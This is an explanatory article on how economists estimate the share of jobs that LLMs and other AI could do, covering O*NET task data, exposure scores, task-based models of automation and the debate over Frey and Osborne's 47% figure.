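# How Researchers Estimate the Share of Human Jobs That Transformer-Based AI Could Do

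## What the question asks and what data answer it

For more than a decade, economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate how much paid work machines could take over from people. They usually break each occupation into tasks, score each task for whether an AI system could do it or speed it up, and combine the scores into a share of jobs or workers. Since 2023, much of this research has dealt with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a neural-network design from 2017.

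Published estimates of the share of jobs AI could do range from a few per cent to more than half. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, reviewed the older literature and found one estimate of roughly 50% of US employment at high risk of automation and another of 9% across the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Newer estimates also vary widely. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used an existing set of task scores and varied one weight, the credit a task gets when AI could speed it up only with extra software. The number of American workers in highly exposed occupations rose from 5.5 million to 74.1 million, or from about 4% to about 57%. The share of jobs AI could do depends on what counts as a job and what counts as doing it.

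### Tasks, occupations and jobs

The labour economist David Autor, quoted by Epoch AI, defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output", such as moving an object or resolving a discrepancy. An occupation is a category of similar jobs in official statistics, and researchers treat it as a list of tasks. A job is one person's actual post, which may include tasks missing from the occupation's list and may lack some that are on it.

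Much of this research takes its lists from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. The current classification has 1,016 occupational titles, and O\*NET publishes data for 923 of them. The occupational titles cover about 56,000 job titles, the names that people and employers use.

One of the 923 is billing and posting clerks, the people who prepare invoices and keep track of what customers owe. The page O\*NET's *Billing and Posting Clerks* has 28 tasks for them, including these:

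- Verify accuracy of billing data and revise any errors.
- Resolve discrepancies in accounting records.
- Contact customers to obtain or relay account information.
- Answer inquiries regarding rates, routing, or procedures.
- Encode and cancel checks, using bank machines.

An LLM can plausibly help with the first four. It cannot do others on the list, such as feeding a paper check into a bank machine, weighing envelopes, and clearing equipment jams. Some entries are outdated, such as "operate typing, adding, calculating, or billing machines". Medical billers and statement clerks both fall under this heading, so they get the same 28 tasks, even though one may spend the day on hospital records and the other on bank statements.

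O\*NET's ratings show how much jobs differ within an occupation. Its *Task Statements* defines a task as "core" if at least 67% of workers rate it as relevant and its importance averages at least 3 out of 5; all other tasks are "supplemental". The page *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* gives preparing payroll 93 out of 100 for importance, second only to running accounting software, but lists it as supplemental. With a score that high, it can only have missed the core list on relevance, so payroll must be central to some bookkeepers' jobs and absent from many others. A score for "bookkeepers" therefore describes a composite job that perhaps nobody holds exactly.

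Each task belongs to one occupation. O\*NET also groups tasks into broader "detailed work activities" that several occupations share, and scoring these activities on their own can be misleading. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) noted in *GPTs are GPTs*, the benchmark study for later work on LLMs, that a casino cashier and an online merchant both "execute sales or other financial transactions". The cashier does this in person with cash, while the merchant does it entirely on a computer.

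### From task lists to numbers of workers

Most of the ratings come from surveys of people who hold the jobs, and some from occupational experts. Respondents rate how relevant and important each task is and how often they do it. The frequency scale has seven steps, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more" (O\*NET, *Data Dictionary*, 2026). The August 2026 release added new data from workers and experts for 208 of the 912 occupations that have such data, so most of the ratings in it are from earlier releases (O\*NET, *What's New?*, 2026). NCDA, an American association for career counsellors, reported that the Labor Department asked the public in June 2026 how to modernize the program.

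Researchers get the number of people in each occupation from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys employers about staffing and pay, because O\*NET's surveys do not measure it. Both sources follow the government's Standard Occupational Classification, so a researcher can match them code by code. For billing and posting clerks, the Bureau reports 429,800 employees in 2024 and median pay of $48,500 in 2025. A researcher who concludes that AI could do half of the clerks' 28 tasks applies that result to all 429,800 people, then combines them with workers in other occupations to get a national total.

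O\*NET's occupations do not match the official classification exactly. The classification has catch-all categories for workers who fit nowhere else, and O\*NET publishes no data for those categories themselves. O\*NET also splits some official occupations into specialties but does not report how many people work in each. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and AI exposure, gives every specialty within an occupation the same weight.

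As Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, the employment data mostly cover people who have legal status, work in the formal economy and are not self-employed. Freelance bookkeepers and undocumented farmhands, for example, are largely missing from both the numerator and the denominator, so the result is a share of employees, not of everyone who works.

The task lists also leave out some work, and it is harder to judge how much. Eloundou and colleagues worry that the lists may systematically omit things a competent worker does tacitly, and they concede that their analysis would "largely be invalidated" if the lists misrepresent how people work. Even ordinary tasks can be missing. O\*NET keeps a separate file of new or revised tasks that it proposes to ask about in future surveys. In February 2026 the file had 328 entries, and one of the new tasks for medical laboratory technologists was blood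 typing. A missing desk task makes the exposed share of an occupation too low, while a missing hands-on task makes it too high. The database doesn't show which kind of omission is more common.

O\*NET does not record how long a task takes. Workers report how often they do a task, but a daily task may take two minutes or six hours. To estimate durations, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, had a language model judge, for many pairs of tasks, which one takes longer each time it is done. They then solved for durations that fit those judgments and add up to a typical working day.

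### Four choices behind every share

Even with perfect data, a researcher's estimate would depend on several choices, the most basic being what "could perform" means. A strict definition requires AI to do the whole task unaided. Eloundou and colleagues use a looser one: they count a task as "exposed" if access to an LLM could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality, meaning that whoever receives the output would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. They call the one-half threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it partly because raters could interpret it easily. Under this definition, checking invoices counts as exposed if an LLM could halve the time it takes, even if a clerk still has to spend the other half. Epoch AI distinguishes full automation of a task from partial automation, which makes the worker more productive, and from deskilling, which lets a less skilled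 worker do it, and finds that much of the literature blurs all of these. Most studies also consider only whether the technology is capable, not what it would cost to use.

The estimated share also depends on what is counted. Suppose a firm has 60 clerks paid $50,000 a year and 40 managers paid $100,000, all working the same hours, with 20 listed tasks for each occupation. AI can do 14 of the clerks' tasks, which take up 40% of their time, and 4 of the managers' tasks, which take up 10% of theirs. The same judgements about what AI can do then give four different shares.

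| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18 of 40 | 45% |
| Working hours | 40% of 60 people's time plus 10% of 40 people's time | 28% |
| Workers in occupations where AI can do over half the tasks | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Wages paid for the hours AI could cover | $1.6 million of $7 million | 23% |

Real occupations show the same effect. According to the task scores that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues examined, LLMs could help with 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, such as writing treatment plans and keeping records. Those tasks take up only 16% of working time, because the therapist spends most of the day giving massages.

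The 60% in the table also depends on a cut-off. It includes every clerk, because AI can do more than half of a clerk's tasks, and no managers. If the researcher applied the same one-half rule to hours, the share would fall to zero, because AI could cover only 40% of a clerk's day. The cut-off matters at national scale too. Eloundou and colleagues estimate that about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, but only about 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. Either figure could accurately be reported as the share of workers that AI affects.

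The date is probably the easiest of the four to overlook, and most scores don't include one. Epoch AI found that only surveys of experts attach years to their predictions, while the other methods rate tasks as more or less susceptible to automation. Eloundou and colleagues state that they make no prediction about when anyone will develop or adopt the tools. Their rubric described the models available through ChatGPT before GPT-4 and the software that developers could build on them. Mouchel and colleagues observe that economists still use those 2023 scores in employment research in 2026, although AI systems can now operate a browser and other software through many steps under a person's direction. Mouchel and colleagues treat their own numbers as valid for one point in time, and built their index so that they can recompute it as systems change.

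### Transformers, language models and the system assumed

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A transformer is one design for such a network. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network then passes these lists through many layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates each token's list with information from other tokens, and calculates from the tokens themselves how much each should contribute. In the sentence "the clerk returned the invoice because it was wrong", attention lets the list for "it" draw heavily on the list for "invoice". Finally, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

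Developers make an LLM by training such a network on enormous amounts of text, repeatedly adjusting its parameters to improve its next-token predictions. They then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. To write an answer, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many current models also take in images and sound. The "GPT" in ChatGPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer, but Eloundou and colleagues point out that developers can also build LLMs on other designs.

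Whether a system is a transformer hardly affects an estimate of the share of jobs it could do. Raters judge whether a system would halve the time a task takes, so another design of equal ability would get the same scores. The scores do change when researchers change their assumptions about the equipment used with the model.

A chatbot on its own only returns text or other content, so a billing clerk has to paste in the data and act on the reply. Eloundou and colleagues found that 3% of US workers had more than half of their tasks exposed when human raters assumed that kind of system. The figure rose to as much as 49% when the raters also allowed for additional software and other generative models, such as image generators.

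A software agent is an intermediate case. It runs an LLM in a loop and lets it operate other programs, so it could open the accounting system, trace a discrepancy and draft the email to the customer. Mouchel and colleagues had their raters assume an agent that can plan, browse the web and use office software through the worker's login, but has no custom link to company systems, no private data, and no physical sensors or moving parts. Under that definition, any task that consists mainly of physical work scores zero.

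Robots would change those zeros, and engineers already use transformers to control some robots, but commonly used exposure scores mostly leave robots out. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* includes the caution that its exposure measures do not cover all robotics or "embodied AI", meaning AI that acts through a physical body. A low score for a roofer is therefore based on a system without hands, and does not measure what a transformer-controlled robot could do on a roof.

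## The economic model of work as a set of tasks

Exposure scores are based on a model of work from labour economics, where researchers began to describe jobs as collections of tasks in the early 2000s. The theory behind the model explains when it makes sense to count tasks, and why even an accurate count can't be converted into a number of jobs lost.

### From skill levels to tasks

Economists used to sort workers by education, usually into a high-skilled and a low-skilled group, and ask whether new technology made one group more productive than the other. This fitted evidence from the late twentieth century, when the American firms and industries that took up computers also employed more college graduates, a pattern economists called skill-biased technical change. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) objected that this term named the correlation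 without explaining what computers do that makes graduates more valuable to an employer.

The older approach also had trouble explaining wages. It assumed that technology always makes workers more productive, so even a technology that mainly helps graduates should raise everyone else's real wages a little. But Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) point out in *Tasks at work* that the real wages of less-educated Americans have stagnated or fallen over several decades, and that fewer of them have jobs. A model with two skill levels also cannot easily explain why employment moved out of factories and clerical offices into both better-paid professional work and low-paid services.

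The task approach distinguishes workers' skills from the tasks they perform. Autor (2024) defines a skill as a worker's expertise in performing tasks. A graduate, a school-leaver and a computer might all be able to reconcile the same set of accounts, at different speeds and costs. Unlike the older model, the task approach allows technology to replace people in a task entirely.

### Computers and routine tasks

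Autor, Levy and Murnane asked which tasks a computer could carry out. They began with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions punched on cards, and argued that modern computers, like the loom, can only follow the instructions they are given, though they do so quickly and accurately. They called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. Many tasks that people find easy are not routine. Reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque was non-routine in 2003, because nobody could write down the rules a reader follows. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made the general point decades earlier when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell."

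They then predicted what computers would do to four groups of tasks.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic and interactive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service: computers replace workers | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing: computers make workers more productive |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace workers | Cleaning, truck driving: little effect either way |

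The model predicts that computers will replace people in routine tasks. If a computer and a clerk can do the same routine task, the clerk's pay for it cannot stay above what the computer costs, and that cost kept falling. The model also assumes that routine and non-routine tasks are poor substitutes for each other. A lawyer who can search the case law cheaply does better legal research, but still has to write the argument. So as routine work gets cheaper, firms want more of the non-routine work that goes with it, and some people who used to do routine work move into it.

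To test this, Autor and colleagues matched census and survey data for 1960 to 1998 with the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the Labor Department's predecessor to O\*NET. They ranked jobs by how much of each type of task they involved, on a scale from 0 to 100 based on the 1960 workforce. Between 1970 and 1998, the average for routine cognitive tasks fell by 8.7 points, and the average for non-routine interactive tasks, such as managing people, rose by 11.5. Routine work had been growing in the 1960s, so the timing of the decline fits the hypothesis. The industries that did the most routine work in 1960 later used computers more, although the routine share accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in computer use between industries.

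They estimate that these shifts explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates from 1970 to 1998. Almost half of that came from changes within occupations whose names stayed the same. A secretary in 1998 did different work from a secretary in 1977, so scores based on a fixed task list can become outdated.

LLMs contradict the premise that a machine needs explicit rules. Developers train an LLM on text until it can draft a contract, without programming in the rules for drafting one. LLMs can now at least partly do legal writing, diagnosis and persuasion, which the 2003 table lists as work that computers would support. Epoch AI found that newer, AI-focused measures all rate managers and professionals as more exposed than the traditional measures did. Autor, Levy and Murnane had allowed for this possibility, writing that flexible, creative tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves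 to computers. They noted that pattern-recognition software such as neural networks was under development but had so far played little part.

Cheap machines still replace people in the tasks machines can do and raise the value of the tasks they can't. But whether a task is routine no longer predicts whether a machine can do it, so researchers have to score tasks directly.

### The boundary between workers and machines

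Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the version of the task model that most economists now use. It builds on a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, in which the economy grows because inventions let capital replace labour in making particular products.

The model starts with a long list of tasks that firms must complete to produce anything. For each task, a firm compares the cost of using a person with the cost of using a machine and picks the cheaper option. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and checks 60 invoices in that time, so each check costs 50 cents. If software can do it for 10 cents, the firm uses the software. If no software can do it, the firm uses the clerk whatever the wage.

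Economists then order the tasks from those where machines have the greatest advantage to those where people do. Machines do every task up to some boundary, and people do the rest. The share of tasks that machines do, *m*, rises when machines become able to do more tasks or when their cost falls relative to wages.

The simplest version needs one more assumption, which is that firms always spend the same fraction of their budget on each task. If a task gets cheaper, they buy proportionately more of it. Suppose also that an hour of work and an hour of machine time produce the same amount of any task they can both do. With *L* hours of work spread evenly over the workers' tasks and *K* hours of machine time spread evenly over the machines' tasks, total output *Y* is

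Y = (K / m)^m × (L / (1 − m))^(1 − m)

Each task takes an equal slice of spending, and people do a fraction 1 − *m* of the tasks, so they receive that fraction of total income. If *w* is the hourly wage, then

w × L = (1 − m) × Y

Dividing both sides by *Y* gives labour's share of income, which is 1 − *m*. When machines take over more tasks, the spending on those tasks goes to the owners of the machines, and labour's share falls by the share of tasks that moved. If machines go from doing 30% of tasks to 50%, labour's share drops from 70% to 50%.

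In the same equation, the demand for labour, measured as the total that firms pay workers, is labour's share, 1 − *m*, multiplied by total output. Automation reduces labour's share, and the resulting loss in total pay is the displacement effect. Automation also makes tasks cheaper, so firms produce more and need more of the tasks that people still do. The resulting gain in total pay is the productivity effect. This gain is roughly the share of tasks automated multiplied by the average saving on each, and Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of AI's effect on productivity follows the same logic.

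New technology can also create tasks for people, such as the programming, integration and customer service functions that came with recent technologies. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this third effect reinstatement. In the simple version, suppose machines do 50% of tasks. If new tasks for people then replace a tenth of all tasks, and machines were doing all the tasks replaced, labour's share rises back to 60%. Acemoglu and Restrepo showed in 2018 that an economy can keep growing with a stable labour share if new tasks arrive fast enough to offset automation, though the arithmetic does not guarantee that they will.

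### One wave of automation, two outcomes

Two hypothetical economies each have 100 hours of labor. One has 150 hours of machine time and the other has 600. In both, machines do 30% of tasks until an invention lets them do 50%. The equations above give these results, with wages in units of output per hour.

| | 150 machine hours | 600 machine hours |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | 70% to 50% | 70% to 50% |
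| Output | 208 to 245 (up 18%) | 315 to 490 (up 55%) |
| Wage if all 100 hours stay employed | 1.46 to 1.22 (down 16%) | 2.21 to 2.45 (up 11%) |
| Hours employed if the wage cannot change | 100 to 71 | 100 to 123 |

The displacement effect is the same in both economies. Workers' share of output falls from 70% to 50%, so output must rise by 40% to keep their total pay unchanged. It rises by only 18% in the economy with few machines, where demand for labour falls, and by 55% in the other, where demand for labour rises. Firms in both had good reason to automate, since before the invention an hour of work cost 3.5 times as much as an hour of machine time in the first economy and 14 times as much in the second. A machine can therefore be much cheaper than the worker it replaces and still lower wages overall.

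If the first economy built more machines over time, its wage would return to 1.46 once it had about 212 machine hours, up from 150.

Autor and Kausik (2026) proved a more general form of this result in *Resolving the automation paradox*. In a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that maximises the average wage depends only on capital per worker. When the labour share is above that level, automation that lowers it raises wages. The US labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. They estimate that the falling share contributed about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that the labour share in the United States and 11 other rich countries is above the wage-maximising level.

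The proof is firmer than the estimates, which rely on one standard formula for the whole economy. The estimates for the 11 other countries also rely on pooled data, which leave a wide margin of error. Autor and Kausik say the result is about average wages. Wages could fall in some sectors, and inequality would probably rise because few people own much capital. Autor and Kausik would also expect wages to fall if the labour share fell because companies gained market power.

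### Beyond the simplest version

Real firms can change the fraction of their budget they spend on each task, and *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) uses a version of the model that allows for this. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, a task that automation makes cheaper takes up less of the budget, which pushes labour's share back up. Restrepo shows that displacement still outweighs this effect, so a firm that automates ends up with a lower labour share than comparable firms that don't. Whether labour's share rises or falls across the whole economy is harder to establish, because automation also changes wages everywhere and moves sales between firms.

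For the same reason, company-level success stories are weak evidence about total employment. Firms that automate often hire more people than their competitors do, as the model predicts, because lower costs win them customers. Some of those customers come from competitors, who may be cutting staff.

The size of the saving also varies widely. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines "so-so" technologies when they are just good enough to replace people but hardly cheaper. These displace workers as fully as a much more capable machine that takes over the same tasks, but they have almost no productivity effect, so they are worse for workers.

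The best evidence that these effects matter in practice comes from comparing groups of workers. Acemoglu and colleagues divided the US workforce into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and birthplace, and estimated how many tasks each group lost to automation or gained from new work between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks, its wage fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours per person fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wage rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. Together, task losses and gains account for 67% to 84% of the changes in wages between groups.

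These are relative changes, though. A regression that compares groups cannot detect a productivity gain that all of them share, so a group with a 12% relative loss could have seen its actual earnings rise or fall. Displaced workers also compete for other people's tasks, which spreads the loss to groups that automation never touched directly. Addressing either problem required a fuller model, with estimates of how easily each group replaces another. The period also ends before LLMs, so the figures reflect displacement by robots and conventional software, while the tasks LLMs affect are done by different people.

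### What task-counting takes from the model

The model justifies adding up tasks only if tasks are separate pieces that firms can hand over to machines one at a time. Restrepo assumes that within a narrow task a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker, as a welding robot is for a person welding car parts. Restrepo also describes two cases that relax this assumption. People may have to tend the machine, as women and children tended the spinning machines that replaced skilled artisans, or customers may prefer to deal with a person.

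Separability also means that removing one task does not change the others. A billing clerk may resolve discrepancies quickly because they checked the invoices that morning. If software checks the invoices instead, resolving a discrepancy could take longer, and an estimate that scores the two tasks separately would overstate the saving. Some economists have built models in which firms cannot split a job's tasks this way, and their conclusions about pay and employment can be quite different.

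To cut jobs, a firm must also be able to reassign the remaining tasks. Suppose a firm has 60 billing clerks and AI takes over tasks that fill 40% of each one's working day. The remaining work would occupy 36 clerks full time, but to employ only 36, the firm has to combine what remains of the 60 jobs into full-time jobs. A large billing office may be able to do this easily. If the 60 clerks instead work at 60 small firms, combining the jobs may be impossible, and the more likely result is that all 60 keep their jobs and have time for something else.

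The model's boundary separates tasks that machines do from tasks that people do, but Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score also counts tasks that an LLM would only speed up. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo treat a speed-up as a separate kind of change and compare it to a better drill, which makes a worker more productive only at drilling. They find that the effects of speed-ups on wages are fairly small and can be negative. If customers want a fixed number of holes, faster drilling means less work for drillers. So it would be a mistake to put an exposure score of 50% into the formula as a rise of 50 percentage points in *m*.

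Even a perfect measure of *m* would not give a number of jobs, because the model describes tasks, hours and wages rather than jobs. The employment figures in the worked example depended on the amount of machinery and the assumption that wages were fixed, and the same 20% of tasks led to 29 fewer hours of work in one economy and 23 more in the other. A list of task scores doesn't include the amount of machinery, how wages respond or how fast new tasks appear, all of which a forecast of job losses needs.

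## Automation risk: whole occupations or their tasks

Before LLMs, the best-known estimates of how much work machines could do used a measure called automation risk. This is the probability, according to a statistical model, that machines could do an entire occupation or job. An exposure score, by contrast, usually reflects the share of tasks that AI could speed up. An automation risk of 90% means that the occupation closely resembles others that experts have called fully automatable. It does not mean that machines could do 90% of the tasks, or that 90% of the workers will lose their jobs.

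An occupation can have a high automation risk but low exposure to LLMs. Roofers score low for LLM exposure, but "The Future of Employment", the study that made the term "automation risk" famous, puts their risk at 90%. That study covers robots as well as software.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) asked which American jobs computers and robots could take over. They began with Autor, Levy and Murnane's model but dropped its premise that machines can only do routine tasks. They argued that, given enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task outside three groups, which they called "engineering bottlenecks": handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creative work, and work that needs social intelligence.

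Frey and Osborne then worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, based on O\*NET's descriptions. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they thought that existing computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, "conditional on the availability of big data", and a 0 otherwise. They allowed for employers simplifying some tasks to suit the machines, and picked the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019), a critique of their study, counted 37 occupations with a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants, and 33 with a 0, including lawyers, nurses and plumbers.

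To extend these labels to other occupations, Frey and Osborne chose nine O\*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks. The table gives the average scores of the occupations estimated to be at low or high risk.

| Bottleneck | O\*NET variable | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | 36 | 40 |
| | Manual dexterity | 22 | 36 |
| | Cramped work space, awkward positions | 19 | 31 |
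| Creative intelligence | Originality | 51 | 32 |
| | Fine arts | 12 | 1 |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | 51 | 37 |
| | Negotiation | 44 | 30 |
| | Persuasion | 48 | 32 |
| | Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 34 |

They used the 70 labelled occupations to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled cases how to sort new ones. From an occupation's nine scores, the classifier calculates a number *f*, which represents how automatable the occupation is, and converts it into a probability:

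P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 50%, an *f* of 2 gives 88%, and an *f* of −2 gives 12%. Their method, a Gaussian process, assumes that occupations with similar scores have a similar *f*, and it allows a curved relationship between the two. For an occupation unlike any of the 70, the probability moves towards 50%.

To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the 70 occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked the first higher about 89% of the time. A simpler linear model scored 83%, and guessing would give 50%. The labels therefore follow a pattern in the nine variables. The test cannot show whether the labels were right, and Frey and Osborne acknowledge that nobody can know this until someone has automated the occupation.

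Finally, Frey and Osborne calculated a probability of automation for all 702 occupations with usable data, which covered 97% of US employment. These included the 70 that experts had already labelled, so the classifier could override the experts. They had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the classifier gave waiters a 94% probability. It gave surveyors, whom the experts had labelled automatable, 38%. Frey and Osborne thought such changes probably corrected mistakes in the labels.

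Frey and Osborne rated an occupation high risk if its probability of automation was above 70% and low risk if it was below 30%. They put 47% of US employment in 2010 at high risk, 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk. The high-risk group included most workers in transport and logistics, office support and production. Risk generally fell as pay and education rose. For example, the probability was 94% for paralegals and 3.5% for lawyers.

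Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two". They made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", since that would depend on wages, regulation and public acceptance, among other things. The 47% is therefore an estimate of technical potential over an approximate timeframe.

### Problems with the labels and the cut-off

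The whole method depends on the 70 labels, and Coelli and Borland doubt that the experts knew enough about the occupations. The experts labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although O\*NET's task list for them includes interviewing workers and recommending changes to a company's operations. The experts also judged occupations on the condition that big data was available, which left out the work of collecting data. Of the 13 non-routine cognitive occupations they labelled automatable, 12 score average or above on "getting information", so collecting data is part of the job.

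The high-risk occupations in the table also need more dexterity than the low-risk ones, even though Frey and Osborne treated dexterity as an obstacle to automation. Coelli and Borland found that the three perception and manipulation variables had no clear relationship with the experts' labels but were positively related to the final probabilities. A likely reason is that manual jobs tend to score low on originality and social skills, which raises their estimated probability. For example, the classifier gave roofers a 90% probability, although they need good balance and skilled hands.

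The estimate also depends heavily on the 70% cut-off. The experts had labelled delivery drivers as automatable, but the classifier gave them 69%, so they were not counted in the 47%. When Coelli and Borland repeated the calculation for employees only, they got 48% with the original cut-off, 64% with a cut-off of 50%, and 31% with a cut-off of 90%.

### Workers' own accounts of their tasks

Frey and Osborne gave every worker in an occupation the same probability of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, allowed for differences between jobs within an occupation. They used PIAAC, an OECD survey of adult skills that asks people how often they do tasks such as selling, giving presentations or working with their hands.

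The American survey data group workers into broad categories, so Arntz and colleagues could not match each worker to just one of the 702 occupations. They assigned each worker all the Frey and Osborne probabilities that might apply, then fitted a model that predicted the probability from the worker's tasks and other characteristics. They gave more weight to the probability closest to each worker's prediction, refitted the model, and repeated this until the weights settled. The final model let them estimate the risk for each worker in the United States and 20 other countries.

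Only 9% of American workers had an automation risk of at least 70%. The average for the 21 countries was also 9%, with national shares ranging from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Austria.

Arntz and colleagues explain the lower figure by noting that people in supposedly high-risk occupations do many things that are hard to automate. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a risk of 98%, but in another American survey, only 24% of these clerks did their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had a risk of 92%, and only 4% worked with neither. These figures make full automation less plausible, though they do not show how much of the day such contact takes up or whether an employer could do without it.

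The same researchers, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, then tried to isolate the effect of differences within occupations. *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017) reported that accounting for these differences, with everything else held equal, reduced the high-risk share of US jobs from 38% to 9%. According to the think tank Policy Network, the 38% comes from applying Frey and Osborne's occupation-based approach, and both figures use the 70% cut-off. The gap between Frey and Osborne's 47% and this 38% must then have some other cause, such as the different data.

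### A yes-or-no model and a fractional model

Later work suggests that much of the gap comes from the type of statistical model. In *The future of employment revisited*, Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023) surveyed 35 machine-learning and industry experts in Austria around the end of 2017 on whether technology would replace the typical tasks of the country's most common occupations "to a significant degree" within ten years. This is a looser standard than Frey and Osborne's, which required that machines could do all of the tasks.

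They then used the answers in two ways. For a yes-or-no model, they kept only occupations on which at least 75% of the experts agreed, and labelled each one 1 or 0. For a fractional model, they used the share of experts who had answered yes. They combined both sets of answers with PIAAC data on workers' tasks. They fitted the models on German workers, whose occupations the survey records in more detail, and then applied them to Austrian workers.

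| Experts' answers used in the model | Tasks used | Workers at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, with at least 90% agreement | Each worker's own | 57% |
| Yes or no, with at least 75% agreement | Each worker's own | 45% |
| Yes or no, with at least 50% agreement | Each worker's own | 24% |
| Share of experts answering yes | Each worker's own | 12% |
| Share of experts answering yes | Median for the occupation | 20% |

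Changing the model while using each worker's own tasks reduced the high-risk share from 45% to 12%. With the new model, using each worker's own tasks instead of the median for the occupation reduced the share from 20% to 12%. In these data, differences within occupations matter, but the type of model matters more. Lorenz and colleagues do not report a yes-or-no model with median tasks, so their results don't show exactly how much of the whole gap comes from each cause.

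In the Austrian survey, 75% of the experts answered yes for general office clerks and 25% for cleaning supervisors. Suppose that clerks spend six hours a day at a computer, cleaning supervisors spend two, and the model's only input is computer time. The model then estimates a risk for each of four secretaries who spend different amounts of time at a computer.

| Hours at a computer | Risk in the yes-or-no model | Risk in the fractional model |
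|---|---|---|
| 3 | Close to 0% | 37% |
| 4.5 | Close to 100% | 57% |
| 5 | Close to 100% | 63% |
| 6 | Close to 100% | 75% |

The yes-or-no model is fitted to a yes for the clerks and a no for the cleaning supervisors. Its best-fitting curve is extremely steep, with the step at four hours, so it puts three of the four secretaries at high risk. The fractional model is fitted to 75% and 25%, and its curve rises gently between them, which puts only one secretary above the 70% cut-off. Both models draw on the same expert opinions, but the yes-or-no labels leave out the quarter of experts who disagreed. With more occupations and variables, the difference is smaller but goes in the same direction.

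A fractional model will also produce a low figure when its variables predict poorly. Suppose machines could do exactly half of all jobs, but nothing in the survey helped predict which half. The model would estimate 50% for every worker, so no workers would be above 70%.

Coelli and Borland suspect that something similar explains most of the drop in the American figures. In PIAAC, American workers fall into just 39 occupation groups, and each group can include occupations with very different probabilities of automation. If the survey's questions about tasks don't distinguish between those occupations, the estimates move towards the middle and fewer of them exceed 70%. The 9% may therefore understate the share of jobs machines could do, although the 47% may also be too high.

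Lorenz and colleagues consider the lower shares more plausible because the fractional model did better on data held back from the fitting. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with the actual values, compared with just over 0.6 for the yes-or-no model. This is fairly weak evidence, since the two models predicted different things. The fractional model also had almost twice as many observations, because it kept the occupations that the experts disagreed about.

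### Frey and Osborne's reply

In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) responded to Arntz and colleagues and to a newer OECD study by Nedelkoska and Quintini, which had put 14% of jobs at high risk. They repeated that their 47% figure was not a prediction, and argued that it was not extraordinary by historical standards. The share of the American workforce in agriculture fell from more than 40% in 1900 to less than 2% by the time they wrote.

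They thought differences within occupations probably mattered little, because a cashier or taxi driver does much the same work everywhere. Where differences exist, they expected companies to simplify the work to suit the new technology. Farm labourers' tasks in 1900 varied slightly with soil and weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor. The Austrian results partly support this view, since individual differences alone reduced the estimate by only eight percentage points.

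They also objected to the variables that Arntz and colleagues used, which included sex, education and income as well as tasks. In such a model, a female taxi driver with a PhD has a lower risk than a man who has driven a taxi for decades, though a self-driving car could replace either of them. The criticism is fair, but income and education may partly stand in for tasks that the survey does not ask about. For example, a highly paid accountant probably does more advising than a junior one. The OECD study left out demographic variables and still found only 14%, so those variables cannot account for most of the gap.

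Osborne and Frey's point about the middle of the distribution is stronger. In the OECD study, the median job had a 48% probability of automation, and 32% of jobs had a probability between 50% and 70%. The headline figure of 14% leaves these jobs out because it counts only jobs above 70%.

Frey and Osborne defended their model by arguing that it reproduced the experts' labels more accurately than the OECD's linear model did. They also argued that its probabilities cluster near 0% and 100% because it could classify most occupations with confidence. Coelli and Borland think the clustering is more likely an artefact of using this type of model on labels that were split almost evenly. The Austrian study also found that the clustering depended on the model. Its yes-or-no model produced two clusters, while its fractional model produced a single hump in the middle.

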